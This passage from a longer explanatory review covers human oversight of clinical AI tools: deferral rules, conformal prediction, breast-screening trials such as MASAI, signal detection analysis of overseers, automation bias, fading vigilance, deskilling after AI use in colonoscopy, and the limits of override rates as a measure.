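The calcium deposit shows the advantage of learning to defer, since the radiologist is much better than the tool at recognising it. The blurred scan is more troubling, because the tool keeps it despite a 30 percent chance of being wrong. The radiologist would do slightly worse, so this minimises expected errors, but few hospitals would accept an automatic report on such a scan. A sensible department would repeat the scan, but neither rule includes that option.

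The simple rule also treats a missed bleed and a false alarm as equally bad. Developers can weight the two errors differently, but someone has to choose the weights.

Learning to defer needs a record of the person's past decisions. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most work in this area assumes one model and one human, and learns the deferral rule in advance from labelled data and observed expert decisions. These assumptions don't fit a hospital that has several radiologists and no record of a new one's decisions.

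### Conformal prediction sets

A model can also give a list of possible answers instead of a single one. Conformal prediction guarantees that the probability of the list containing the right answer is at least a level chosen in advance. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe how a system can act without a person when the list has one answer and leave the choice to a person when it has several.

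Suppose a hospital wants a tool to name the type of bleed and to include the right type 95 percent of the time. A common version of the method works as follows:

1. The hospital takes 999 past scans with known answers that the tool has not trained on.
2. For each scan, it calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the tool gave to the correct type.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as its cut-off.
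4. For each new scan, the tool lists every type whose error score would be at or below the cut-off.

If the new scan comes from the same population as the old ones, the score of its correct type is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000. It therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 950, which puts the correct type on the list. This holds even for a poor model, though its lists are longer.

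The guarantee that the system's list of possible answers will include the right one 95 percent of the time is an average over all scans. The rate may be lower for patients who have had brain surgery, and the guarantee may fail when the hospital buys a new scanner. It also doesn't apply separately to the cases the system decides alone. Suppose the only possible answers are "bleed" and "no bleed". A list with both answers is always right, so every error occurs in scans that get one answer. If 300 of 1,000 scans get both answers and go to a person, the guarantee allows about 50 errors, all among the 700 scans the system reports alone. Their error rate would be about 7 percent, rather than the 5 percent a hospital might expect.

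When a case reaches a person, the list narrows their options. Sterz and colleagues report that people were more accurate on certain tasks when they could choose only from the list. A plausible reason is that the restriction rules out some of their mistakes. But if the list omits the right type of bleed, a radiologist who has to choose from it will be wrong, however clearly they see the bleed. Letting radiologists choose outside the list allows them to give the right answer, but it also allows the mistakes that the restriction prevented.

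### The Swedish mammography trial

Much of the field evidence on routing comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, although the great majority of women screened have no cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in southwest Sweden, tested whether an AI score could identify the scans that need a second reader. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading without AI between April 2021 and December 2022.

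*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a system that used risk scores to decide how many radiologists read each examination. Software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and, if it was 8 or higher, could turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the images without them. The researchers told them to recall women for further tests if their risk was in the top 1 percent, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

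*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial's workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main result. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening.

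| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

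With AI support, radiologists did 44.2 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers than with double reading. The trial also tested whether AI-supported screening led to at most 20 percent more interval cancers than double reading. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the trial met its target but did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

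For routing to work, the score has to concentrate cancers in a small group, and it did. In an earlier analysis of 39,996 women in the AI group, Lång and colleagues found that 208 of the 244 cancers were in the 7 percent of women with a score of 10. Radiologists found only six cancers in the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7.

MASAI is good evidence for this workflow, but it does not directly test deferral. The score measured the risk of cancer, not the software's uncertainty, and at least one radiologist read every examination. The software also showed radiologists its scores and marks, so the trial cannot separate their effect from that of routing. Removing a second reader would not normally increase detection, so the extra cancers were probably found mostly because of the scores and marks. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to influence radiologists, expecting fewer false alarms on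 low-risk scans and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones.

The radiologists recalled only 38.9 percent of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction, and Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' discretion with keeping false alarms low. Most of the 16 radiologists were experienced, and the trial used one type of mammography machine and one AI product. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses used breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) as an endpoint.

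A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further and removed the radiologist from low-risk cases. The system automatically labelled these examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The study included 31,301 women, and AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that about two-thirds of examinations never reached a radiologist. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, rose by about 15 percent and did not meet the trial's standard for being no worse than usual practice.

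*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) pooled MASAI with two other prospective studies but advised against using the combined result, because the studies addressed different questions. In one of those two, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and in the other it supported a single reader. Researchers in England have launched a further trial at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

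### Errors the system is confident about

In the 1,000-case example, the AI makes 20 errors among the cases it keeps. The person never sees those cases, so the total number of errors can't fall below 20, however skilled or careful the person is. A radiologist may also miss errors on the scans they do see, but that problem has different remedies.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared two versions of a breast screening model. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which are found between screenings, the share stayed at about 45 percent. Under MASAI's routing rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader, and a scheme that sent fewer cases to people might have given some of them none. Many interval cancers cannot be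 seen on the earlier image, so not all of these were errors. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which 20 to 30 percent had shown highly suspicious signs.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study. Using AI scores to choose which exams radiologists read could have cut their reading by about 70 percent, but it would have missed 2.7 percent of the cancers they had found at screening under the existing system.

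Confident errors are also hard to learn from. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting in which a language model answers queries or passes them to experts, and the system learns the right answer only for the queries it passes on. If the system wrongly classes some type of case as easy, the error can last indefinitely, because the system never passes on the cases that would correct it.

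A hospital can avoid this circularity by having people check a random sample of the automatic decisions, but the sample has to be fairly large. In the 1,000-case example, the AI is wrong on 2.5 percent of the cases it decides automatically, so checking 40 of them would find about one error.

A system can also use AI only to add cases to people's work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design saves no reading time, but radiologists can still catch a cancer that the AI confidently dismissed.

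### People with limited time and changing accuracy

The basic form of learning to defer treats the person's accuracy as fixed. In the example, deferral prevents 30 errors when the person is 85 percent accurate but adds four when overload lowers that accuracy to 68 percent. The rule that caused the overload would keep sending the same 200 cases.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to send each case to a person based on the case and how much work the person has already done. It models the person's accuracy as varying with that workload. The system is designed to get as many final decisions correct as possible while keeping the person's share of cases between a lower and an upper limit. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses the related problem of experts whose accuracy changes over time.

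Limiting how many cases go to a person can help even if it leaves some uncertain cases with the AI. Suppose that the AI would be right on 60 percent of its 100 least certain cases and on 80 percent of the next 100, which gives the same average of 70 percent. If the person takes only the first 100 and stays 85 percent accurate, they make 15 errors. The AI makes 20 errors on the second 100 and 20 on the 800 it would keep in any case. The total is 55 errors, compared with 50 if the person could review all 200 cases without tiring and 84 if they were overloaded.

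Deferring a case to a person also causes delay. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, deferred queries join a queue for the experts, so the system has to weigh both the expert's time and the wait, which depends on the backlog. A CT tool might therefore send an uncertain scan to a radiologist on a quiet afternoon but not when forty others are waiting. That may reduce total harm, but two patients with identical scans would be handled differently without knowing it.

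*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the system must learn what each person or model is good at while assigning cases, and each has a long-run limit on how many it can take. The method doesn't need a complete record in advance, but the system has to assign real cases, such as patients in a hospital, before it has learned who handles them well.

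All of these methods rest on the assumption that uncertain cases are the ones that benefit from combining person and machine. But Dai and Singh, cited in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025), found that leaving AI out altogether sometimes gave better outcomes for medium-risk patients, where uncertainty was greatest. AI worked best as a first filter for low-risk patients and as a second opinion for high-risk ones. A hospital that defers uncertain scans to a radiologist therefore also has to decide whether to show the radiologist the tool's prediction.

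### Who sets the routing rule

The equations start from a given penalty for asking a person and derive the threshold from it. In practice, someone chooses both, and the choice determines which patients' examinations a person reads. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of ways to combine AI with radiologists, describes how studies set their thresholds. In one simulation, researchers set the cut-off in advance so that the AI would clear about half of the examinations without a human reader. Another study took its threshold from a separate dataset, and a third displayed the vendor's default risk categories.

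Choosing a cut-off to target half the workload bases the decision on staffing, and the number of missed cancers follows from that decision. This can be reasonable where radiologists are scarce, but it is still a judgement about how much risk to accept to save time, and patients cannot see that judgement in an accuracy figure.

The effect of a rule can also change while the rule stays the same. With the threshold still at 10, the newer software version that gave more cancers the top score would also have sent more of them to a second reader. A change in the incoming images can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography system in England's National Health Service. When the system ran at 12 sites without affecting care, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold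 needed recalibrating.

A hospital that uses such a system therefore needs someone who can see how many cases the tool decides itself, check a sample of them and change the threshold. In Baum and Laux's terms, that person exercises anticipatory oversight. The radiologist who receives the deferred scans usually has no say in the threshold, and the research on deferral rarely specifies who does.

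## How people notice or miss an AI system's errors

Having a radiologist check an AI tool's reading of a CT scan prevents harm only if the radiologist notices when the tool is wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing this task with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people judge whether a faint tone or light is present. The theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell wrong outputs from sound ones and how readily that person reports an error.

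### Hits, misses and false alarms

An overseer's judgement of an output has four possible results.

| | The output is wrong | The output is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer flags it | Hit | False alarm |
| The overseer accepts it | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs that the overseer flags. In the theory, every output gives the overseer some evidence of an error. Wrong outputs give more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap, so a calcium deposit may look more like a mistake than a real one does. The overseer flags an output when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. If the evidence from both kinds of output follows normal distributions with the same spread, then

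sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means the overseer flags sound and wrong outputs equally often. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means the overseer flags them readily.

Suppose the tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and the radiologist has a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The radiologist catches 14 errors, misses 6 and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 sound outputs. Sensitivity is 0.524 + 1.645, or about 2.17, and the criterion is about 0.56. The radiologist is a fairly capable overseer, yet only 14 of the 63 flags (22 percent) are correct, because sound outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

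If the same radiologist lowered the criterion to 0, they would catch about 17 errors and raise about 136 false alarms, with no change in their ability. Accuracy is a poor guide to either figure. The original radiologist judges 945 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, while someone who accepted every output would judge 980 correctly but catch no errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that two designs for AI assistance can lead to similar accuracy and similar agreement with the AI, even though one of them changes how much evidence users require before deciding.

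### When errors become rarer

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats the checking of AI-assisted work as signal detection, gives the standard formula:

β* = (share of outputs that are sound ÷ share that are wrong) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

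β* is a likelihood ratio. The overseer should flag an output when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a sound one. In the example, the first factor is 49. The radiologist's actual criterion corresponds to a ratio of about 3.4 (under the normal model, the natural logarithm of β equals c × d′). That is the best choice if a correct decision matters about 14.5 times as much for a wrong output as for a sound one.

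Suppose the vendor improves the tool, but the radiologist's sensitivity and the relative importance of each kind of error stay the same. The radiologist can keep the old criterion or switch to the one that is now best. The table gives approximate results for 10,000 outputs.

| Wrong outputs | Caught, old criterion | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Caught, new best criterion | False alarms |
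|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 490 | 22% | 140 | 490 |
| 50 | 35 | 498 | 7% | 23 | 109 |
| 10 | 7 | 500 | 1% | 2 | 12 |

With the best tool, nearly 99 of every 100 flags a radiologist raises are wrong if they keep the old criterion, and if they adapt sensibly, they miss eight errors in ten. Patients are still better off in the second case because only 8 errors get through instead of 60, but the improvement comes almost entirely from the tool. People do tend to adapt in this direction. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) notes that the perceived frequency of a signal is known to affect people's criteria in many domains.

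A more accurate tool can also make its remaining errors harder to recognise. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* considers a system that diagnoses 90 percent of cases correctly and doctors who diagnose 80 percent correctly, and asks how often the doctors could tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. If there are only two possible diagnoses and doctor and system err independently, they disagree in 26 percent of cases, and the system is right in 69 percent of those. Doctors therefore need some sign of which disagreements to act on, because overriding the system every time they disagreed would do more harm than good.

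### Why unfair outputs are harder to detect

If an AI system makes an inaccurate claim about a patient, a later scan or operation may reveal the error. An unfair output can be harder to notice because it may look reasonable. Suppose a hiring tool gives a woman's recorded interview 62 points out of 100, but would have given an equally good interview by a man 70. The score is unfair, but the manager has only the woman's interview to look at. Jakob and colleagues call the missing comparison a contrast case, and observe that people judging possible discrimination often lack one.

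In five studies, participants learned a rule for using three performance scores to decide which employees deserved a pay rise. They then reviewed many decisions by a panel of supervisors and flagged those that might be biased. Participants' expectations about who typically suffers discrimination changed how readily they flagged a decision. Harm to the employee, such as a denied pay rise, also had a large effect on this readiness, but only a small effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell biased decisions from unbiased ones. Although the decisions came from people, an overseer of AI may likewise be quick to suspect bias that fits a familiar pattern and overlook bias that doesn't.

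Most overseers also lack an agreed rule for what counts as unfair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that an analysis of unfairness detection must first choose a standard. A hiring tool might select equal shares of men and women yet reject a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, passing one plausible test of fairness and failing another. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) imagine a provider that sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own fairness benchmark, and ask whether the deployer's overseer would have to accept it. Until someone settles on a standard, nobody can classify the overseer's decisions as hits or misses.

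Reviewers can check whether an AI system makes more errors for one group than another by comparing results across cases, but they need many cases. Suppose an AI tool that reads CT scans misses 10 percent of bleeds in men and 20 percent in women. Among 50 men and 50 women with bleeds, it would miss about 5 and 10, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Among 200 of each, it would miss about 20 and 40, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. Safety officers can make this comparison only if the hospital records misses by group.

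Designers can also give the person making the decision information about fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that such explanations made decisions fairer in an experiment on parole. These explanations still depend on the standard of fairness their designer chose.

### What an overseer needs in order to notice

Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, and they set three preconditions for it:

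- Information availability: the relevant cues must reach the overseer in time. If the tool's software never reveals that a scan came from an unfamiliar scanner, the radiologist can't take it into account.
- Information detection: the overseer must notice the cues. A warning in small type beside a bright red box may be available and still go unseen.
- Information interpretation: the overseer must weigh the cues correctly. A radiologist may see the warning and not know that it makes a negative result much less reliable.

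A failure at any of these points leads to a miss, but the remedies differ. More training won't help a radiologist who never receives the information, and another dashboard won't help one who misreads the cues already on the screen. Gaube and colleagues add that prior beliefs and the perceived downsides of errors and interventions influence interpretation. A hospital that complains about every delay therefore raises its radiologists' criterion for questioning the tool, whatever its written policy.

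### Automation bias

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. It describes errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

Some of the effects in the review are very large. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists AI-generated categories for mammograms. Wrong categories cut accuracy from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. Bond and colleagues (2018) had 30 physicians interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Incorrect automated diagnoses cut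 accuracy from about 85 to 42 percent among physicians training in cardiology and from about 86 to 27 percent among the other physicians.

Experience therefore helps with some errors more than others. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists made more errors of commission, but errors of omission were similar in all groups. Matzen and colleagues (2024) likewise found that people noticed an AI's false alarms more easily than its missed targets. This matters for the CT tool because its most dangerous error is an unflagged bleed, which, unlike a wrong flag, gives the radiologist no place to look.

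Most studies in the review measure automation bias by counting how often people agree with incorrect recommendations, which in signal detection terms means counting misses. This measure is flawed because a participant who rejected every recommendation would show no automation bias but would be useless as an overseer. Error rates in experiments are also often artificial. In the electrocardiogram study, half of the single automated diagnoses were wrong, and no hospital would keep a tool that inaccurate. The experiments show that a wrong suggestion can lead experts to miss an answer they could have reached, but they can't be used to estimate how many such errors a hospital should expect in a normal month.

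People's opinions of AI advice do not reliably predict whether they will follow it. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from an AI as lower in quality, but relied on it anyway. Romeo and Conti cite earlier reviews that link automation bias to heavy mental load and to output that is hard to check. Higher system accuracy can also strengthen the bias, because users see less reason to check.

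Three studies in the review found no general automation bias. In one, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked participants to use algorithmic scores in employment decisions about teachers. Participants were more inclined to end the contracts of low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than those of Dutch teachers with similar scores. They followed the advice selectively, when it matched a stereotype. An overseer who does the same might correct some of an AI system's errors but approve the discriminatory ones.

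Language models produce open-ended text, and its style can also mislead users. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent writing, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Neither is a reliable sign, because a model can write fluently and add references even when its answer is wrong.

### Fading vigilance

Unlike automation bias, which can affect a single decision, a loss of vigilance develops as a person keeps watching. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. An overseer who waits for rare errors in a mostly reliable system has a similar job, and Gaube and colleagues consider people poorly suited to it.

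A radiologist's hit rate can fall because they are tired and look less carefully, which lowers sensitivity, or because they have seen so few errors that they have come to expect none, which raises the criterion. The false-alarm rate helps to distinguish these causes, which a hospital can't do if it counts only the errors its staff catch. If hits and false alarms both fall, the criterion has probably risen, and a reminder that errors do occur might help. If hits fall while false alarms stay level or rise, the radiologist has become worse at telling the AI's errors from its correct outputs, and a break or a shorter shift is more likely to help.

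### Explanations that persuade without helping

Designers often add explanations to help people judge an AI system's output, such as a heatmap that colours the regions of a scan that most influenced the result. An explanation improves error detection only if it looks different when the output is wrong. If it makes right and wrong outputs equally convincing, people become less likely to flag any output as wrong (a higher criterion) but no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones (unchanged sensitivity).

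Several experiments in Romeo and Conti's review fit the second description. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) found that heatmaps improved radiologists' accuracy on mammograms only when the AI was right, and tended to promote over-diagnosis when it was wrong. This was probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reinforced unwarranted trust. Cecil and colleagues (2024) attributed the problem to the mental effort of processing complex explanations.

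Simpler explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that explanations with little information made people the most vulnerable to wrong recommendations. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) tried several formats, and none significantly improved people's ability to detect incorrect recommendations. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions. They recommend explanations that prompt people to verify the output themselves. A heatmap of the bleeds the CT tool found, for example, does little to help a radiologist find a bleed the tool missed.

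### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation also erodes the skills of the people who oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this "irony of automation" as follows: the more a system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of the situation, which leaves them least prepared to intervene when it matters most.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and build knowledge, so they become worse at assessing the work. Those who learn a task with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. Repeated approvals also wear down attention. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train later systems on the judgements of people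 whose oversight has declined.

The evidence includes reports by software developers, research on overreliance and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of it is about using AI more than overseeing it. The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

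### Skill after exposure to AI in colonoscopy

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that at the end of 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. After that, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the tool was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the about three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

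They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before the introduction (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 percent). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The adjustment accounts for these differences but not for unrecorded ones, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Sánchez notes that trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients could have contributed. After AI was introduced, the date determined which patients received it, but this did not make the earlier and later periods comparable. A stronger design would also have followed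 similar centres without AI to see whether detection fell there too.

An observational study like this can show that unaided detection fell after the tool arrived and make some explanations less likely, but it can't establish that the tool caused the fall or what changed in the endoscopists. Three months seems a short time to lose skills built over decades, so they may have searched less carefully on days without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that the lost findings were mostly less serious, but advanced adenomas were too rare for a precise comparison.

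A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested the same question differently. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (polyps are growths, and not all are adenomas).

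| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Adjusted odds after, compared with before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Neither group showed a significant change in unaided detection after using AI. The interval for experienced endoscopists excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate (an odds ratio of 0.69), but not a smaller one. The two studies used different measures and AI products, so the comparison is rough. The Norwegian endoscopists also went through the phases in a fixed order, and the inexperienced ones gained practice over roughly two years, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

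*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study, by Okumura and colleagues, reaches a similar view. The colonoscopy evidence as a whole makes the Polish result look more like a warning than an established effect. It also tests Mitchell and colleagues' claim only indirectly, because the Polish and Norwegian researchers measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught its mistakes. The two abilities are connected, since a doctor who can't find a growth unaided won't notice that the tool has missed it. But a doctor who can still find growths unaided could stop checking for them whenever the tool is on.

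### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One way to reduce the influence of an AI's answer is to have people commit to their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this along with two other "cognitive forcing functions", which made people wait for the AI's answer or request it. According to Romeo and Conti, these designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than simple explanations or displays of uncertainty did, and performed about as well when the AI was right. Participants trusted and liked the designs less because they took more effort, so user satisfaction is a bad way to choose between such designs.

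Showing people the AI's answer first and asking them to judge first both have drawbacks. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that showing doctors the AI's answer first improved diagnostic accuracy overall but made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who judged first sometimes stuck to their initial answer, and those whose answer the AI confirmed could become too trusting later. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that people relied more on their own judgement when they had longer to study a problem before seeing the AI's answer, and were more swayed by the AI when they had to decide quickly afterwards.

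A hospital could hide the CT tool's markings until the radiologist has recorded a first impression. The reading would still not be fully independent, because the tool moves suspected bleeds up the waiting list, and the radiologist can infer from a scan's earlier position that the tool flagged it. This extra step would also use up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

Another option is a hypothesis-driven design, in which the AI presents evidence for and against possible answers but recommends none, leaving the conclusion to the person. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports that people using such designs kept evidence thresholds similar to those of people working without AI.

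### Planting errors

An organisation can also mix known errors into the overseer's work. If a hospital planted 30 errors among the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example, the same radiologist would catch 35 of the 50 errors, and 42 percent of their flags would be right instead of 22 percent. Errors would also seem less rare, which should make the radiologist less likely to raise the criterion. The hospital would have to remove every planted error before it could affect a patient, and if the planted errors were obvious, radiologists would learn to look for the wrong things.

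Planted errors also let the hospital measure sensitivity, since it knows the right answers. The calculation can fail when there are only a few planted errors. If a radiologist catches all five, the hit rate is 1 and its z-score is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* explains the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors. The corrected hit rate is 5.5 ÷ 6, or about 92 percent.

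The closest evidence on planted errors in Romeo and Conti's review is a study of the order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses. Nourani and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what the system could do, while those who saw strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Planting errors could also lead people to underestimate a system, so a hospital that did this would need to check whether staff reject correct outputs as well as whether they miss errors.

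### Training and uncertainty displays

Evidence supports training overseers in the task itself more strongly than teaching them about AI in general. Kücking and colleagues (2024) tested 210 nurses and physicians on assessing wounds and found that those trained in wound care followed the AI's wrong advice less often. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, while those with extensive knowledge relied on it in the most balanced way. A short introductory course on AI might therefore increase overseers' confidence more than their competence.

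In a study of staff selection by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), telling people about possible AI errors made them check more thoroughly, which improved their decisions, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect on how much they checked. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching overseers to recognise their own fatigue, rotating them to protect attention, and organising work so that they keep practising the underlying skill. Radiologists, for example, could read some scans every week without the AI tool.

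The design of the display can help or hinder people in detecting an AI's errors, even when the AI stays the same. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information extracted by an AI. Both the information they received beforehand and the way the screen presented the results significantly affected how well they detected errors.

Showing a system's uncertainty tells people where to look for errors, but in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, it reduced reliance on wrong answers less than making people think first did. It also has the same limit as deferral based on confidence. A display can direct a radiologist to the scans where the tool's uncertainty is high, but when the tool is wrong and its uncertainty is low, the display gives the radiologist another reason to accept the error.

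## How oversight is measured

Gaube and colleagues describe three standards of effective oversight: error detection, handover and synergy (which other researchers call complementarity). Hit rates and false-alarm rates measure only the first, by showing how well overseers notice an AI system's errors. Gaube and colleagues don't prescribe a measure for each standard, but the measures below fit their descriptions.

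| Standard | A measure that fits | For the CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Share of system failures in which a person takes over in time, and how well they then do unaided | How long a scan that never reached the AI server waits before a radiologist reads it, and how accurate that reading is |
| Error detection | Hit rate, false-alarm rate, and share of detected errors that the person puts right | How many of the tool's missed bleeds end up in the final report |
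| Synergy | Accuracy of person and system together, compared with each alone | Whether radiologist and tool together make fewer errors than the radiologist alone and the tool alone |

A hospital can meet one standard and fail another. For example, radiologists who read scans well unaided will cope with a server failure, but may overlook the tool's misses when it is working. Synergy is the hardest of the three standards to measure because it requires the right answer for every scan and a record of what the radiologist and the tool would each have concluded alone.

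### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate, the share of AI outputs that people change or reject, is much easier to collect, because software can log overrides automatically and nobody needs to know the right answers. But a low rate may mean either that the tool is excellent or that the radiologist signs off on everything, and a high rate may come from a poor tool or a stubborn radiologist.

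The rate provides little information, as an invented example shows. A radiologist reads 100 difficult scans and decides whether each shows a bleed. The radiologist then sees the tool's answer and can switch to it or keep the first answer. When the two answers agree, the radiologist changes nothing.

| Who is right at first | Scans | What the radiologist does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
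| Both | 60 | Keeps the shared answer | 60 |
| Only the tool | 20 | Switches to the tool's answer in 14 | 14 |
| Only the radiologist | 10 | Holds firm in 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |

The radiologist alone would have been right on 70 scans and the tool alone on 80. Together they are right on 80, so the pair beats the radiologist but not the tool.

The radiologist overrode the tool 12 times, a rate of 12 percent, and half of those overrides were mistakes. Another radiologist with the same first answers and the same override rate could do far better or far worse. If that radiologist overrode the tool on all ten scans where only they were right, and on two where the tool was right, the pair would be right on 88 scans. If all 12 overrides fell on scans where the tool was right, the pair would be right on 68, fewer than the radiologist would get right alone.

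Counting how often people change their minds has the same weakness. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) studies how people's overestimation of their own competence affects their reliance on AI. It defines a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. All three radiologists have a switch fraction of 18 out of 30, or 60 percent.

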